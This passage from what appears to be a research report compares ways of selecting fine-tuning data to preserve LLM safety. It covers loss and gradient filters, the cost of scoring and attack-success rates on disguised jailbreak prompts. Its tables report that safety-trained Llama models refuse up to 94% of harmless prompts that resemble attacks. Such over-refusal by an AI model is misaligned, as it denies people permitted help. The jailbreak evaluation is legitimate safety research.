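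The examples that these filters reject differ greatly from high-gradient ones. DataShield's riskiest Dolly examples were long answers to open questions and brainstorming prompts, including one that explained how to fake a fever to skip school. Its safest examples were classification tasks and questions about a supplied passage. LARF's riskiest Alpaca examples averaged 333 to 354 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset. Bach and colleagues' high-gradient examples had very short answers on average and were more often classification tasks. A norm filter would therefore discard many examples of the kind DataShield ranks as safest.

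After training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring Dolly examples, Llama 3 had an ASR of 2.0%, below its starting value. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' result for short answers, but both results have the weakness that Llama Guard may miss harm in very short replies. If the result is real, the company could keep most of its short, high-gradient answers and remove some of its long advisory ones. A test would be to rank one dataset by both signals and train on examples that score high on only one.

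### Hard examples that teach refusals

Emphasizing hard examples can strengthen refusals when the examples are about safety. Gupta and colleagues took 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and had each model answer every prompt 64 times. Three classifiers judged each answer by majority vote, and a prompt's difficulty was the share of its answers judged harmful. Difficulty here therefore means failure rate, and the loss was not necessarily high, because the training targets were safe answers that the model had already written.

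Gupta and colleagues kept only the prompts on which a model sometimes failed and sometimes didn't, about 2,400 for each model. They trained on the hardest half or on a random half, always with the same safe answer for a given prompt. In a second pair of runs, they alternated these prompts with harmless ones that resemble attacks, such as role-play prompts, and paired the harmless ones with answers in which the model had complied.

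| Training data | ASR, 8B | Look-alikes refused, 8B | ASR, 3B | Look-alikes refused, 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Without harmless look-alikes of attacks in training, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to between 1% and 3%, but the models refused far more harmless prompts. Refusals rose from 14–22% to 74–94% across two sets of look-alikes, and from about 5% to 32–55% on ordinary harmless prompts.

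Choosing the hardest prompts made almost no difference in these runs, because training on random prompts already brought ASR close to zero. With look-alikes mixed in, training on the hardest half lowered ASR by another 2.8 and 3.4 percentage points, but the models also wrongly refused 14 to 19 percentage points more of the WildJailbreak look-alikes. Each result comes from a single training run.

Mixing in look-alikes is only a partial fix, since refusals of them stayed well above the starting level. It also reduced safety somewhat. On WildGuardMix, another set of disguised requests, the 8B model trained on the random half and look-alikes had an ASR of 4.4%, slightly worse than the untrained model's 3.2%. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless describe all the safety results as well below the starting level.

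The experiment included no fine-tuning on any other task, so it can't show whether such examples protect refusals during the company's training. It does suggest which safety examples to add if ordinary refusals prove too weak.

### What the scoring costs

Scoring examples can use more compute than selection saves. As before, a forward pass on one example takes 1 unit of compute and a full training step takes 3. For the company's 15,000 examples, computing every loss takes 15,000 units, and computing every gradient norm exactly takes 45,000.

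| Plan | Cost, one pass | Cost, three passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train on all 15,000 | 45,000 | 135,000 |
| 3,000 at random | 9,000 | 27,000 |
| 3,000 at random and 150 refusals | 9,450 | 28,350 |
| 3,000 chosen by loss | 24,000 | 42,000 |
| 3,000 chosen by gradient norm | 54,000 | 72,000 |

For a single pass, choosing examples by gradient norm takes more compute than training on all of them. A faster estimate of the norm would reduce the compute to about what choosing by loss takes, which is also roughly what LARF and DataShield need. The moderate-gradient filter repeats its scoring on every batch, so it can't spread that compute over several passes. Training on a random subset plus 150 refusals takes 5% more compute than training on the subset alone.

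SEAL's own timings show why it should be compared with training on a random subset. Training the ranker with a small model took 14 hours and fine-tuning on the best 20% of the data took 3. The total of 17 hours was longer than the 16 needed to train on all the data. Fine-tuning on a random 20% took 3 hours and improved safety by 15.2 points, compared with 14.5 for SEAL, although SEAL did better on the task (4.7 points against 2.9). Shen and colleagues rightly point out that one ranking can serve many later runs on the same data, but a company that fine-tunes once would not benefit from that.

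Self-mined hardness takes the most compute. Scoring 5,000 prompts took 320,000 generated answers, or about 268 for each of the 1,194 examples the 8B model trained on. If generating an answer takes about as much compute as one forward pass over it, scoring took about 90 times as much compute as training, not counting the three judgments per answer. Training on a random half requires only enough answers per prompt to find a safe one.

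### Rules for different conditions

The table gives a sensible rule for each condition that affects the choice. "Experiment" means that someone has tested the rule or something close to it.

| Question | Condition | Sensible rule | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | Updates from hard examples scaled down | Use it where it saves compute, and watch the step size and the number of steps | Inference from the algebra |
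| Correction | No scaling | Avoid the largest gradients and compare with a random subset | Experiment on two models |
| Kind of hardness | Easy question, terse answer | Reword the answer or the prompt | Inference; evidence on short answers conflicts |
| Kind of hardness | New facts in the answer | Keep the example and add safety data | Inference |
| Kind of hardness | Wrong answer | Remove it | Experiment, mainly on image classifiers |
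| Kind of hardness | Harmful request that the model sometimes answers | Train on safe answers, with harmless look-alikes | Experiment on two Llama models |
| Source of targets | People or another model | Rewrite where the wording doesn't matter | Experiment on self-written answers, inference for rewritten ones |
| Source of targets | The model itself, with a way to check answers | Train on correct answers and regenerate them regularly | Experiment on forgetting, with safety as one part of the average |
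| Update method | Full fine-tuning with large steps | Try LoRA or smaller steps before filtering data | Experiment, though LoRA's effect is not isolated |
| Safety data | Available, clean task data | Add refusals worth 1–5% of the data and test harmless requests | Experiment on ordinary data, inference for hard examples |
| Safety data | Available, task data possibly harmful | Replay safety examples with stored scores (DER) | Experiment |
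| Safety data | None | Choose moderate gradients | Experiment under mild training settings |
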